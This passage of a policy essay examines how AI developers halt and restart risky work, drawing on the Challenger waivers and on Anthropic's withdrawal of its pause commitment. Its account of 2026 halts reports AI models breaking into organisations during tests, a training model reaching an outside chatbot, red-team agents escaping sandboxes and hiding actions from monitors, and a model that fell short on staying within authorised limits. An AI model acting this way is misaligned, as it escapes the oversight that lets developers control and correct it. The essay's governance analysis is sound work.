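| Who hears about it? | The board, any regulator and the public, within days | The team that asked for it |

Fernhill should also count its overrides. One override in ten years suggests that the limit is sound and the case was unusual. If the board overrides the limit for four releases out of five, either the limit is wrong or the board isn't enforcing it.

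### The Challenger waivers

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. A presidential commission led by William Rogers found that hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. In 1982, NASA had classed the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle and stopped counting the second ring as a reliable backup.

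Engineers kept finding damaged rings in used boosters. In one joint from a flight in April 1985, the first ring had failed to seal and gas had eroded the second. NASA then imposed a launch constraint, a formal finding that a safety problem is serious enough to justify not launching. The constraint was a hard gate on every later flight.

Lawrence Mulloy, the NASA manager in charge of the boosters, imposed the constraint and also had the power to waive it. He waived it for six flights in a row and then for Challenger. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA had no system that required all levels of management to consider them.

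Each safe return seemed to support the next waiver, but six safe flights are very weak evidence. Solving (1 − p)⁶ = 0.05, the equation behind the rule of three, gives a 95% upper bound of 39% on the chance of disaster per flight. All 24 shuttle flights before Challenger lower that bound only to about 12%.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, attacked another argument for flying. Gas had eroded some rings to a third of the depth at which they would fail, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman pointed out that the designers had not expected the rings to erode. The erosion meant that something was wrong with the joint, so nobody could safely assume the erosion would stop there.

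On the evening before the launch, the forecast was for temperatures below freezing. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. In a conference call they recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the rings on the coldest earlier flight, when gas had got past the first ring in two joints. Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company returned to the call and recommended launching.

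Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the commission that he and his colleagues had to prove beyond doubt at the meeting that launching was unsafe, the reverse of the usual practice. They had good reason to worry about the cold, but they couldn't prove that this launch would fail. If NASA had required proof that launching was safe, the same uncertainty would have kept the shuttle on the ground.

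They could have made a stronger case with data they already had. The discussion focused on flights with damaged rings, which on their own showed no clear link between damage and temperature. The commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all 4 at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest only about 0.3% of the time. That is a strong reason to wait for a warmer day, though it doesn't prove that a launch near freezing would fail.

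### How deviations become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers mostly followed their own rules. When engineers found unexpected damage, they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and recorded that judgement. They then compared later damage with what they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Each step was small, and people higher up saw only summaries in which the problem looked routine.

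Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, rejected this explanation in the 1999 edition of his book *Normal Accidents*. He thought the managers had used their power to overrule engineers who objected, and that Vaughan's emphasis on culture obscured this. Boisjoly's case partly supports him. Boisjoly had warned his superiors in writing in July 1985 that a failed joint could kill people, so the damage had not become normal to everyone.

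Vaughan better explains why six waivers caused so little alarm, while Perrow's account better fits the conference call. Their explanations suggest different remedies. If people gradually get used to a problem, a rule should limit renewals and require a reviewer who hasn't seen the earlier ones. If managers overrule objections to protect a schedule, someone else should make the decision. Fernhill could easily adopt both remedies.

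### Who decides at AI developers

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides on releases, overrides and changes to the *Preparedness Framework*. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

The main check is the board. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse. This works reasonably well for a model on OpenAI's own servers, but a reversal would come too late if the company had already published the weights. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for releasing major models and to give employees who ask a summary of the group's recommendation, but it doesn't promise to tell the public when leadership has rejected that recommendation.

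Anthropic has divided the decision differently. Under version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made it jointly. The board had to approve changes to the policy, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. Both decision-makers were still insiders, but neither could amend the policy alone. Since February 2026, the policy has not promised a pause in the way it once did, as Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports, so there are fewer compulsory stops to override.

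Under Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, a model that has reached a dangerous capability level can go on general release only after an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. An earlier version named three internal councils as examples of such bodies. A committee may be harder for one impatient executive to sway, but outsiders can't easily tell who sits on it or who could overrule it. None of the three companies' policies gives the final decision to anyone outside the company.

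### Seven halts in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work at least seven times between July and November 2026:

| What stopped | Who decided | Trigger | Did a published threshold require it? | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL training of the latest models intended for release | OpenAI | The Hugging Face break-in, then early results for Astra | No | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Stronger sandboxes and monitoring, plus new requirements for the largest run |
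| Work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | OpenAI | Tests that could not rule out Critical hacking ability | In part | 25 days from the announcement to clearance for release | Jobs resumed as they met the controls |
| Tests of hacking ability | Anthropic | Break-ins by Claude models during tests | No | Internal tests were running again by the end of August | New safeguards |
| Higher-risk RL environments | Anthropic | The same break-ins | No | Several weeks, longer for some | A new monitor, with manual review of some environments |
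| Training, testing and internal use of the most capable models with tools | OpenAI | A model in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September | No | 11 days | Attack tests, repairs and a ban on live internet access |
| Release of GPT‑6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Poor results on staying within authorised limits and reporting honestly | No published limit | Open-ended | No restart condition published |
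| Pretraining of the next model | Anthropic | None, according to the company | No | At least six weeks, from November to January | Planned to end when stronger safeguards are ready |

Only the restrictions on Astra came from a threshold the developer had published in advance. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in any Astra work that lacked the extra safeguards the company's framework requires near the Critical level. Nobody outside the company compelled it to act. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily" informed the administration of its plans.

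The framework's halt on all development never took full effect, because OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and announced sufficient safeguards in the same post. It may simply have prepared the safeguards during August. But under a rule like this, a developer can avoid the full halt by waiting to confirm a rating until its safeguards are ready. A firmer rule would apply the full halt from the day testers can no longer rule out the Critical level.

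Four of the other halts followed break-ins or escapes. OpenAI's two-week pause was the first time it had stopped parts of its development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic's pause came after it reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links the company's training pause to two incidents it reported in late July, one involving Mythos 5. No published threshold required either company to stop training after such an event, so their leaders had to judge whether the event was serious enough.

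The shelving of GPT‑6.1 Astra is harder to classify. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised limits and stopping it from giving up too easily. The new model persisted better but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within limits. OpenAI may well have fixed that bar before the tests, which would make this a hard gate, but OpenAI hasn't published the bar. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision, but also wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how OpenAI had reached it.

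Anthropic's delay followed neither an incident nor a published threshold. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had raised its standards for alignment and for protecting weights (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). He called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay is the table's best evidence that a company will sometimes stop without a rule or an immediate scare, although it came a few months after Anthropic's own break-ins.

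Of the seven halts at two companies, one followed partly from a published rule, four from judgement after an incident, one from an unpublished standard, and one from a company's decision to raise its own standards. These are too few to show how well thresholds work in general, but they suggest that capability thresholds leave a large gap. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI had rated GPT‑5.6 Sol, its strongest model before Astra, only High, so a rule triggered only at the Critical level would not have stopped anything in July.

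A developer could fill part of this gap with a threshold for incidents. If a model reached a network it had no permission to use, Fernhill might stop every run that gives tools to a comparable model. Google and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their models in 2026, so an industry-wide rule like this would have applied to at least four companies. Without one, each company could decide privately whether its incident justified a halt.

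The objection to an incident threshold is that staff may not report a small breach if they know the report will stop their work for two weeks. Automatic detection would help, as long as the monitors' alerts go to someone outside the research team. Fernhill could also limit the first halt to a day and extend it only if investigators find that the breach could happen again.

Outsiders may learn about such a judgement only after the halt is nearly over. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks, probably starting before the article appeared. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* points out that both companies paused only the parts of their pipelines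 that they couldn't trust, and only until precautions were in place.

### Restart conditions

A restart condition states what must be true before halted work can resume. Without one, the people who want to restart can ask again every week, and they need to win only once. Suppose Fernhill halts a model until managers "feel comfortable", and each weekly meeting has a 20% chance of restarting it before the fault is fixed. If the repair takes eight weeks, the chance that the halt lasts long enough is

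0.8⁸ ≈ 17%

The pressure to lift a halt probably grows over time. Idle chips cost money every day and rivals keep releasing models, while memories of the incident that caused the halt fade. If there are no further incidents, some people will take that as evidence that the danger has passed, although the reason is that the system is switched off.

NASA returned to flight under quite different conditions after its two shuttle accidents. After Challenger, it redesigned the booster joint while an independent National Research Council committee oversaw the work, and shuttles did not fly for 32 months. In 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up on re-entry because foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and managers had gradually accepted it, much as they had accepted damaged O-rings.

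Columbia's investigators set 15 conditions that NASA had to meet before the next flight. In June 2005 an independent group reported that NASA had fully met 12 of them. The other three were technically very hard, and the group did not call the flight unsafe. The next shuttle flew in July, and a large piece of foam came off its tank. The foam did no serious damage, but NASA grounded the fleet again for most of a year. An organisation is likely to override conditions it can't realistically meet, so whoever sets them should first ask engineers what is achievable.

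OpenAI set a fairly clear condition for ending its September pause. It would resume only when it was satisfied that it had closed the gap and further tests found no similar problem, according to Origo's *Aggasztó dolgot művelt az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája, inkább leállították* (2026). It also decided never to restart the affected run and to begin a new one later with more safeguards. This removes a strong temptation to restart quickly to save the work already done on that run.

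The tests did find similar problems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments, and that some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, explaining that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

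That is a narrower claim than finding no similar problem. Attack tests are supposed to find weaknesses, so finding some is not enough reason to keep a system off. The decision should depend on whether OpenAI repeated the full set of attacks after the repairs and found nothing. A restart condition should require that result, with a new team and new methods of attack, for the same reason that Fernhill's second trial needed new novices.

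Ending a halt should also require outside confirmation. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, so outsiders had no chance to dispute it first. The day before the announcement, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published flaws they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

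Anthropic set conditions for engineers as well as models. It moved about 150 product engineers into security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports. This gives engineers who want to return to their products a reason to finish the repairs, but also a reason to declare them finished too soon, so somebody else should check that the criteria are met.

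Restarting in stages reduces the delay caused by a halt. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how most RL training resumed with a new monitor, while some high-risk environments stayed off until staff could review them by hand. In August, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its more secure environments first. That order is sensible because the results of this work can help the company decide whether to move the rest. It can also weaken a halt, since a company under pressure might relabel ordinary research as safety work to restart it sooner.

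When Fernhill halts a model itself, it could write the condition for ending the halt that same day, before anyone knows how long the repair will take. The condition would name the fault, the test the repair must pass, and the outsider who must confirm the result. Fernhill could set a date for reviewing progress, but the model would stay off if the repair had failed the test by then.

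## How an organisation binds itself, and how Anthropic's pause commitment ended

Fernhill can write a good restart condition on the day it halts a model, but it may be able to delete that condition a month later. The same is true of its threshold, test and override rule. Its contract with an insurer prevents some changes, but few AI developers have announced anything similar, so most of their rules last only as long as they choose to keep them. Anthropic's promise to pause, for example, lasted from September 2023 to February 2026.

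### Why people abandon good plans

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained how a plan can be best when a government announces it but not when the time comes to carry it out. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for dams there. If people build anyway, protecting their houses is worth the cost of a dam. People therefore expect the government to pay for one, and they build. The government makes a sensible decision at every step, but it would have done better if it had been unable to change its mind.

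The same thing can happen inside an AI company. Suppose Fernhill announces that no model will launch without working filters. Engineers who expect the board to waive the rule will put other work first, so the filters will be late. By then customers are waiting, and a waiver seems reasonable. If the engineers had known that the board couldn't waive the rule, they would probably have finished on time, and the rule would have been only a small burden on Fernhill.

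Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how giving up an option can help a negotiator. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who hopes to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller knows he won't pay it.

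Schelling later described people using this method on themselves. At a clinic in Denver, patients addicted to cocaine could write a letter confessing their drug use and leave it with the staff. A doctor might address his to the board that licensed him. The patient then took drug tests at random times, and if a test found cocaine, the clinic sent the letter. The arrangement has much of what a hard gate needs, including tests the patient can't schedule and a penalty that someone else imposes.

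The philosopher Jon Elster used the story of Ulysses to explain self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), and suggested that societies bind themselves similarly through constitutions. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he largely withdrew that comparison. The members of a group want different things, so a constitution often allows one faction to restrict another, or one generation to restrict the next. A society may also be unable to bind itself, because nobody outside it can enforce the restrictions.

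Elster's doubts apply to companies too. The founders who write a safety policy may be binding not themselves but later executives and shareholders, who never agreed to it and may feel little obligation to keep it. But a company does have outsiders, such as courts, insurers and customers, who could enforce the policy if the company is willing to give them that power.

### When a promise holds

Let G be what a company gains by breaking a promise, P the penalty for breaking it, and q the probability that the penalty falls. A company that cares only about money keeps the promise if

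G < q × P

Suppose Fernhill would gain $500 million by releasing a model that failed its test. If it does, it has a 0.8 probability of losing $300 million in customers and staff, rather than a certainty, because people might not find out or might not care. The expected penalty is 0.8 × $300 million = $240 million, which is less than the gain, so Fernhill breaks its promise, and it would do so even if the penalty were certain.

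Fernhill can change this by depositing a bond of $400 million, which it forfeits if it breaks the promise. If the chance of losing the bond is also 0.8, the expected penalty becomes

0.8 × (300 + 400) = $560 million

This is more than $500 million, so the promise holds, but narrowly. It would fail if the gain rose to $600 million or q fell below about 71%. A large company would need a much larger bond. Anthropic's market value was around $1.3 trillion at the end of November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and $400 million is about 0.03% of that.

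The choice of recipient also matters. The recipient gets nothing if Fernhill keeps its promise, so it might accept $100 million to waive its claim. Breaking the promise would then cost Fernhill 100 + 240 = $340 million, less than the gain. The bond should therefore go to someone who can't waive it, or who would lose more from a dangerous release than Fernhill could offer.

Fernhill may also find it cheaper to change the rule than to break it. Suppose loosening the rule openly would cost $60 million in bad publicity. The insurer forbids this after a failed test but not before one. If Fernhill thinks its next model has a 5% chance of failing, the expected gain from loosening the rule now is 0.05 × $500 million = $25 million, so it leaves the rule alone. Once the chance of failure passes 12%, the expected gain exceeds $60 million and Fernhill loosens the rule. Such a company never breaks its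 promise, because it repeals the promise when failure starts to look likely. The bond can prevent this only if Fernhill also forfeits it for loosening the rule.

These calculations treat a company as if it cared only about money. Many people at AI companies care a great deal about safety, and some will keep an expensive promise because they made it. But outsiders can't measure how much these people care or whether they will keep their promises, and the people may leave.

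### Who could undo each device

A company can bind itself in several ways, and they differ mainly in who could release it:

| Device | Who could undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise | The company, by publishing a new version | A day |
| Board with a veto | Whoever can replace the directors or put enough pressure on them | Days to months |
| Trust that elects directors | The trustees and the company together, or shareholders if the terms allow it | Weeks to months |
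| Forfeitable bond | The recipient, if it may waive payment, or otherwise a court | Days with a waiver, probably months or years without one |
| Contract with customers | The customers, one at a time | Days, if they want the new model |
| Keys held by outsiders | The key-holders, or the company if it has kept a copy | Hours |

A board can have much less power in practice than it has in law. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days the company had agreed to bring him back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. A board that blocked a very profitable release could face similar pressure, although this dispute wasn't about a failed safety test.

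Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no financial stake in the company, which protects it from one source of pressure. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The board also has to consult the Trust about changes to the safety policy, but the Trust can't veto them.

A contract with customers is weakest when the customers want what the contract forbids. A hospital that needs a better model may let Fernhill skip a test. An insurer has more reason to refuse, because it would have to pay for an accident.

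Fernhill could encrypt a model's weights and divide the key among five outsiders, any three of whom could unlock the weights together. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names, does something similar with its most important signing key, which can be used only at a ceremony attended by at least three of seven volunteers. In February 2020 a jammed safe delayed the ceremony by several days, which shows that outside control can cause delays even when everyone wants to proceed. This would be harder to do with an AI model, because the company needs the unencrypted weights during training and could secretly keep a copy.

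### Anthropic's promise from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic chose the weakest device in the table, with some added friction from its board. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic said it was adopting its Responsible Scaling Policy of 19 September 2023 unilaterally. It called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Under that commitment, Anthropic would stop training more capable models, or delay releasing them, whenever it couldn't keep up with the required safeguards.

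The policy grouped those safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic's models at the time needed only ASL-2. More dangerous models would need ASL-3, which included filters against misuse and stronger protection against theft. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to specify them once it knew more, so it was promising to pause unless it met standards it had not yet written.

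The commitment also had an exception from the start. Williams and Freund quote a footnote that allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence.

Anthropic widened this exception in October 2024. Under version 2.0, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception no longer required the other developer to be malicious or a catastrophe to be imminent. Anthropic promised that if it did lower its safeguards, it would put significant effort into persuading the American government to act.

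The same version loosened the tests in two ways, both for plausible reasons. Anthropic extended the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six because the short deadline had encouraged rushed work, and admitted that it had finished one round three days late. It also stopped treating a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as an automatic trigger for ASL-3, because it no longer thought the ability was dangerous enough at the level it had first specified.

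A change in May 2025 is harder to judge. Version 2.2 no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The requirement had previously excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and working for a government. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that attackers were more likely to get past its filters. This may well be true, but Anthropic lowered the standard in the same month that it first activated ASL-3 and had to meet it.

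None of these revisions removed the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by calling the policy a "public commitment" not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

### What replaced the pause

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The company added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would not in itself have meant a pause, but Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 security, which it already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels.

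Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that threshold along with the general promise to pause. The new policy took effect on the day Anthropic announced it. The main replacements were:

- **Minimum safeguards.** Anthropic promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. Stronger security against governments is now only a recommendation for the whole industry.
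- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap.** The company publishes safety goals and reports on its progress, but does not consider them hard commitments.
- **Risk Reports.** Every three to six months, Anthropic explains the risks of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on the risk that rivals' models already pose, the board and the Trust both have to approve the report.
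- **Outside review.** This is compulsory only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed information that readers would need to judge the risk.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it explained that it remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it, and the policy now says it would "strongly consider" doing so. It also gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers, which makes the reviews more independent. In July it stopped giving the complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance and promised to show them to at least 200 employees instead. The rest get a version with as little removed as possible. The change protects sensitive information, but it means fewer people can notice a misleading report.

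Later promises also leave the company to judge itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. He doesn't name a test result that would change his mind. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of why Anthropic would recognise such a situation and then stop.

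Amodei may also extend the six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Scripps News reports that Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before newly trained models may help with research on future ones. An outsider can check whether Anthropic waited 14 days much more easily than whether Amodei is satisfied. Amodei hopes to formalise these steps over time. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

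### Exceptions for careless rivals

A developer that stops while its rivals continue may lose its lead without making anyone safer. In 2023 METR suggested that policies include an exception for this situation, in a passage that *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) quotes at length. The developer would first have to try every other way of reducing the danger, including asking for regulation. It would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Requiring such an embarrassing public admission is a good idea because it could discourage developers from using the exception needlessly.

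These are the exceptions that Anthropic and OpenAI actually adopted:

| Policy | What releases the company | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless developer is about to cause a global catastrophe, for example | Partly |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival has passed or is about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Rarely, since it may depend on the rival's private work |
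| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Usually, once the model is public |

OpenAI's exception is better designed than Anthropic's 2024 version because it applies only after another developer has released a dangerous model. Under Anthropic's wording, if Fernhill and a rival each heard a rumour that the other was about to pass a threshold with weak safeguards, both could lower their own safeguards, even though neither would have done so first.

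OpenAI's exception is weak because one careless developer can lower the standard for everyone. If a rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than that rival requires very little. The main protection left is OpenAI's promise to check that overall risk won't meaningfully increase, but a company under pressure could easily decide that it adds only a little risk.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Since version 3.0, it has started with weaker ones and promised to strengthen them in certain cases. It will delay a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. It will also delay such a model if it can't yet match the safety of rivals with comparable models and has strong evidence that all of those rivals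 can show that catastrophic risk is contained.

These conditions will rarely hold. A clear lead is unlikely when the top companies are so close, and a single careless rival makes the other condition fail. Even Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks these commitments have little effect either way. He favours keeping them modest because Anthropic often can't see what its rivals are doing, and he doesn't want it to promise an expensive pause based on guesses.

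### The case for dropping the promise

Karnofsky argues that a pause by Anthropic alone would probably backfire, because some rivals would treat it as a chance to recruit staff and raise money. Anthropic similarly warns that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and that careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. This argument is convenient for Anthropic but could still be right. That depends on how close the rivals are and on whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes other companies safer, which is hard to measure.

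His argument about evidence is stronger. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a model is safe but can't persuade others that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it couldn't make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after funding a substantial randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic says part of the problem is that these studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Karnofsky thinks that if the company had paused at the edge of the grey zone, others would have seen it as raising a false alarm.

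The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to conclude that its models were dangerous. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop, perhaps for years, because it couldn't achieve the necessary security. Karnofsky recalls enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. A Risk Report should be easier to write honestly, since admitting a high risk doesn't automatically stop the company.

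This is a drawback of a hard gate, but it doesn't mean the penalty should be removed. A factory owner who faces closure after a failed inspection also has a reason to hide defects, which is why someone else usually inspects the factory. Anthropic could have kept the pause and given outsiders the decision about thresholds. Karnofsky wants more outside review, but thinks few suitable reviewers exist yet.

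Karnofsky also thinks that impossible targets are poor motivation. The ASL-3 goal was difficult but achievable, and he believes that Anthropic would not have developed such strong defences against jailbreaks without something much like its policy. With ASL-4, staff could either gamble on unlikely projects or make gradual improvements and hope that the deadline came late. A fixed target can also pull effort away from more useful work. He worries that the focus on protecting model weights led Anthropic to neglect ordinary security across the company.

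Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he isn't a neutral witness. But he accepts responsibility for the change, and he had pushed for it since February 2025, so it wasn't a sudden reaction to one launch.

### The case that Anthropic broke a commitment

Critics point out that Anthropic could have promised to pause only if its rivals did the same. Instead, it published a commitment it called unilateral and put the exception in a footnote. Some people trusted or joined the company partly because of that commitment. They expected Anthropic to improve its thresholds and safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the pause that enforced them.

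Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had made a commitment it could not later change, and that the company was responsible for that impression. But he argues that the policy always allowed revisions and that a voluntary pause was never a core aim of the project. Even if both points are true, they don't settle the complaint, because people relied on what Anthropic appeared to promise as well as on the footnotes.

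Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative about version 3.0. They still think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also object that Anthropic largely grades its own work. But they had always doubted that it would pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They particularly like the Risk Reports, which also cover some models that only staff can use.

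Their conclusion depends on that prediction. Replacing the promise with more public information is an improvement if Anthropic was never going to pause. But if there was even a modest chance that the promise would stop a dangerous model, removing it may have done more harm than the reports did good. An uncertain promise can also influence people. Engineers might build safeguards sooner because they think there is a 30% chance that the company will hold the launch.

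Williams and Freund would have liked Anthropic to keep more unconditional promises, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a requirement that the board approve the most capable models. These would not burden the company much, so the argument that rivals would overtake it hardly applies. They also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation, and a commenter on Karnofsky's post accuses him of avoiding responsibility for this. Amodei has since called for legislation.

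### Was the promise ever binding?

No public evidence shows that Anthropic ignored a pause that its old policy required. The company used the policy's own amendment procedure to withdraw the promise before that could happen, so in that sense it repealed the rule rather than breaking it. But a reader who took "commitment" to mean that Anthropic couldn't simply change its mind has a fair complaint.

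The episode fits the credibility condition well. Anthropic kept its promise on ASL-3, when the burden was reasonable, and dropped the part that might have stopped its work for years. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. We would expect a company that could easily amend its rule to do so at about this time. But the timing would also fit a company that had honestly learned that its rule was badly designed, so we can't tell from it which motive mattered more.

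Anthropic had posted no bond and given no outsider a veto, so its case tests only a public promise supported by some internal procedure. It does not show that self-binding always fails. The promise led to better filters and made the company spend money and reorganise its work, and Karnofsky needed about a year to get it changed. But it was not strong enough to make the company accept a long pause.

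Karnofsky wrote in February that he didn't believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Six months later OpenAI restricted its work on Astra, partly because of a published threshold. A restriction of a few weeks may not count as significant, but it suggests he was somewhat too pessimistic about short delays. A company might keep its commitment if that means pausing for two months, even if it would abandon the commitment rather than pause for two years.

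Delaying a release may also cost companies less than they fear. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose after it announced the delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors might react very differently to a delay with no end date. But if they don't punish short delays, G in the formula is smaller than executives assume, and a moderate penalty would be enough to hold them to their promise.

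A company may be reluctant to choose a stronger device, such as a bond, because the executives who decide whether to post it also expect it to be expensive. They are most likely to accept one when customers and insurers offer something in return, or early on, while the threshold still seems far away. Once a model is close to the limit, the executives can see exactly what they would be giving up.

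### Fixed rules when knowledge is changing

Kydland and Prescott's argument for rules is strongest when the people writing the rules understand the situation well, and AI developers often don't. Anthropic's threshold for self-copying and its three-month testing interval both came to seem mistaken within about a year. If Anthropic had been unable to change them, it would have spent time on the wrong problems.

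Even so, a rule that is often wrong can be better than flexible judgement. Suppose Fernhill's fixed limit needlessly delays 3 models in 10, at a cost of $20 million each. The average cost is $6 million per model. Executives who could use their judgement would avoid those delays, but under pressure they would sometimes release a model that the rule would have stopped. If an accident costs $1.98 billion, their judgement is worse than the rule once it raises the chance of an accident by more than

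6 / 1,980 ≈ 0.3 percentage points

Karnofsky objects that the delay might cost far more than this. If each needless halt cost $2 billion, the average cost would be $600 million per model, and judgement would be worse than a fixed rule only if it raised the chance of an accident by more than 30 percentage points. Fixed rules therefore make most sense when a halt is short and the possible harm is very large. A rule that could stop a company for years needs either much better evidence to support it or a way for the company to get out of it.

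A government can suspend a commitment without destroying trust in it, as Britain did under the gold standard. Britain promised to exchange its banknotes for gold at a fixed rate, suspended the promise in 1797 during its war with France, and restored it at the old rate in 1821. Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland argue in *The Gold Standard as a Rule* (1995) that people tolerated such suspensions because the emergency was obvious and they expected the promise to return. The emergency in Anthropic's 2024 exception was not obvious in this way, since outsiders couldn't easily see whether a rival was about to cross a threshold. Version 3.0 had no date or condition for restoring the pause.

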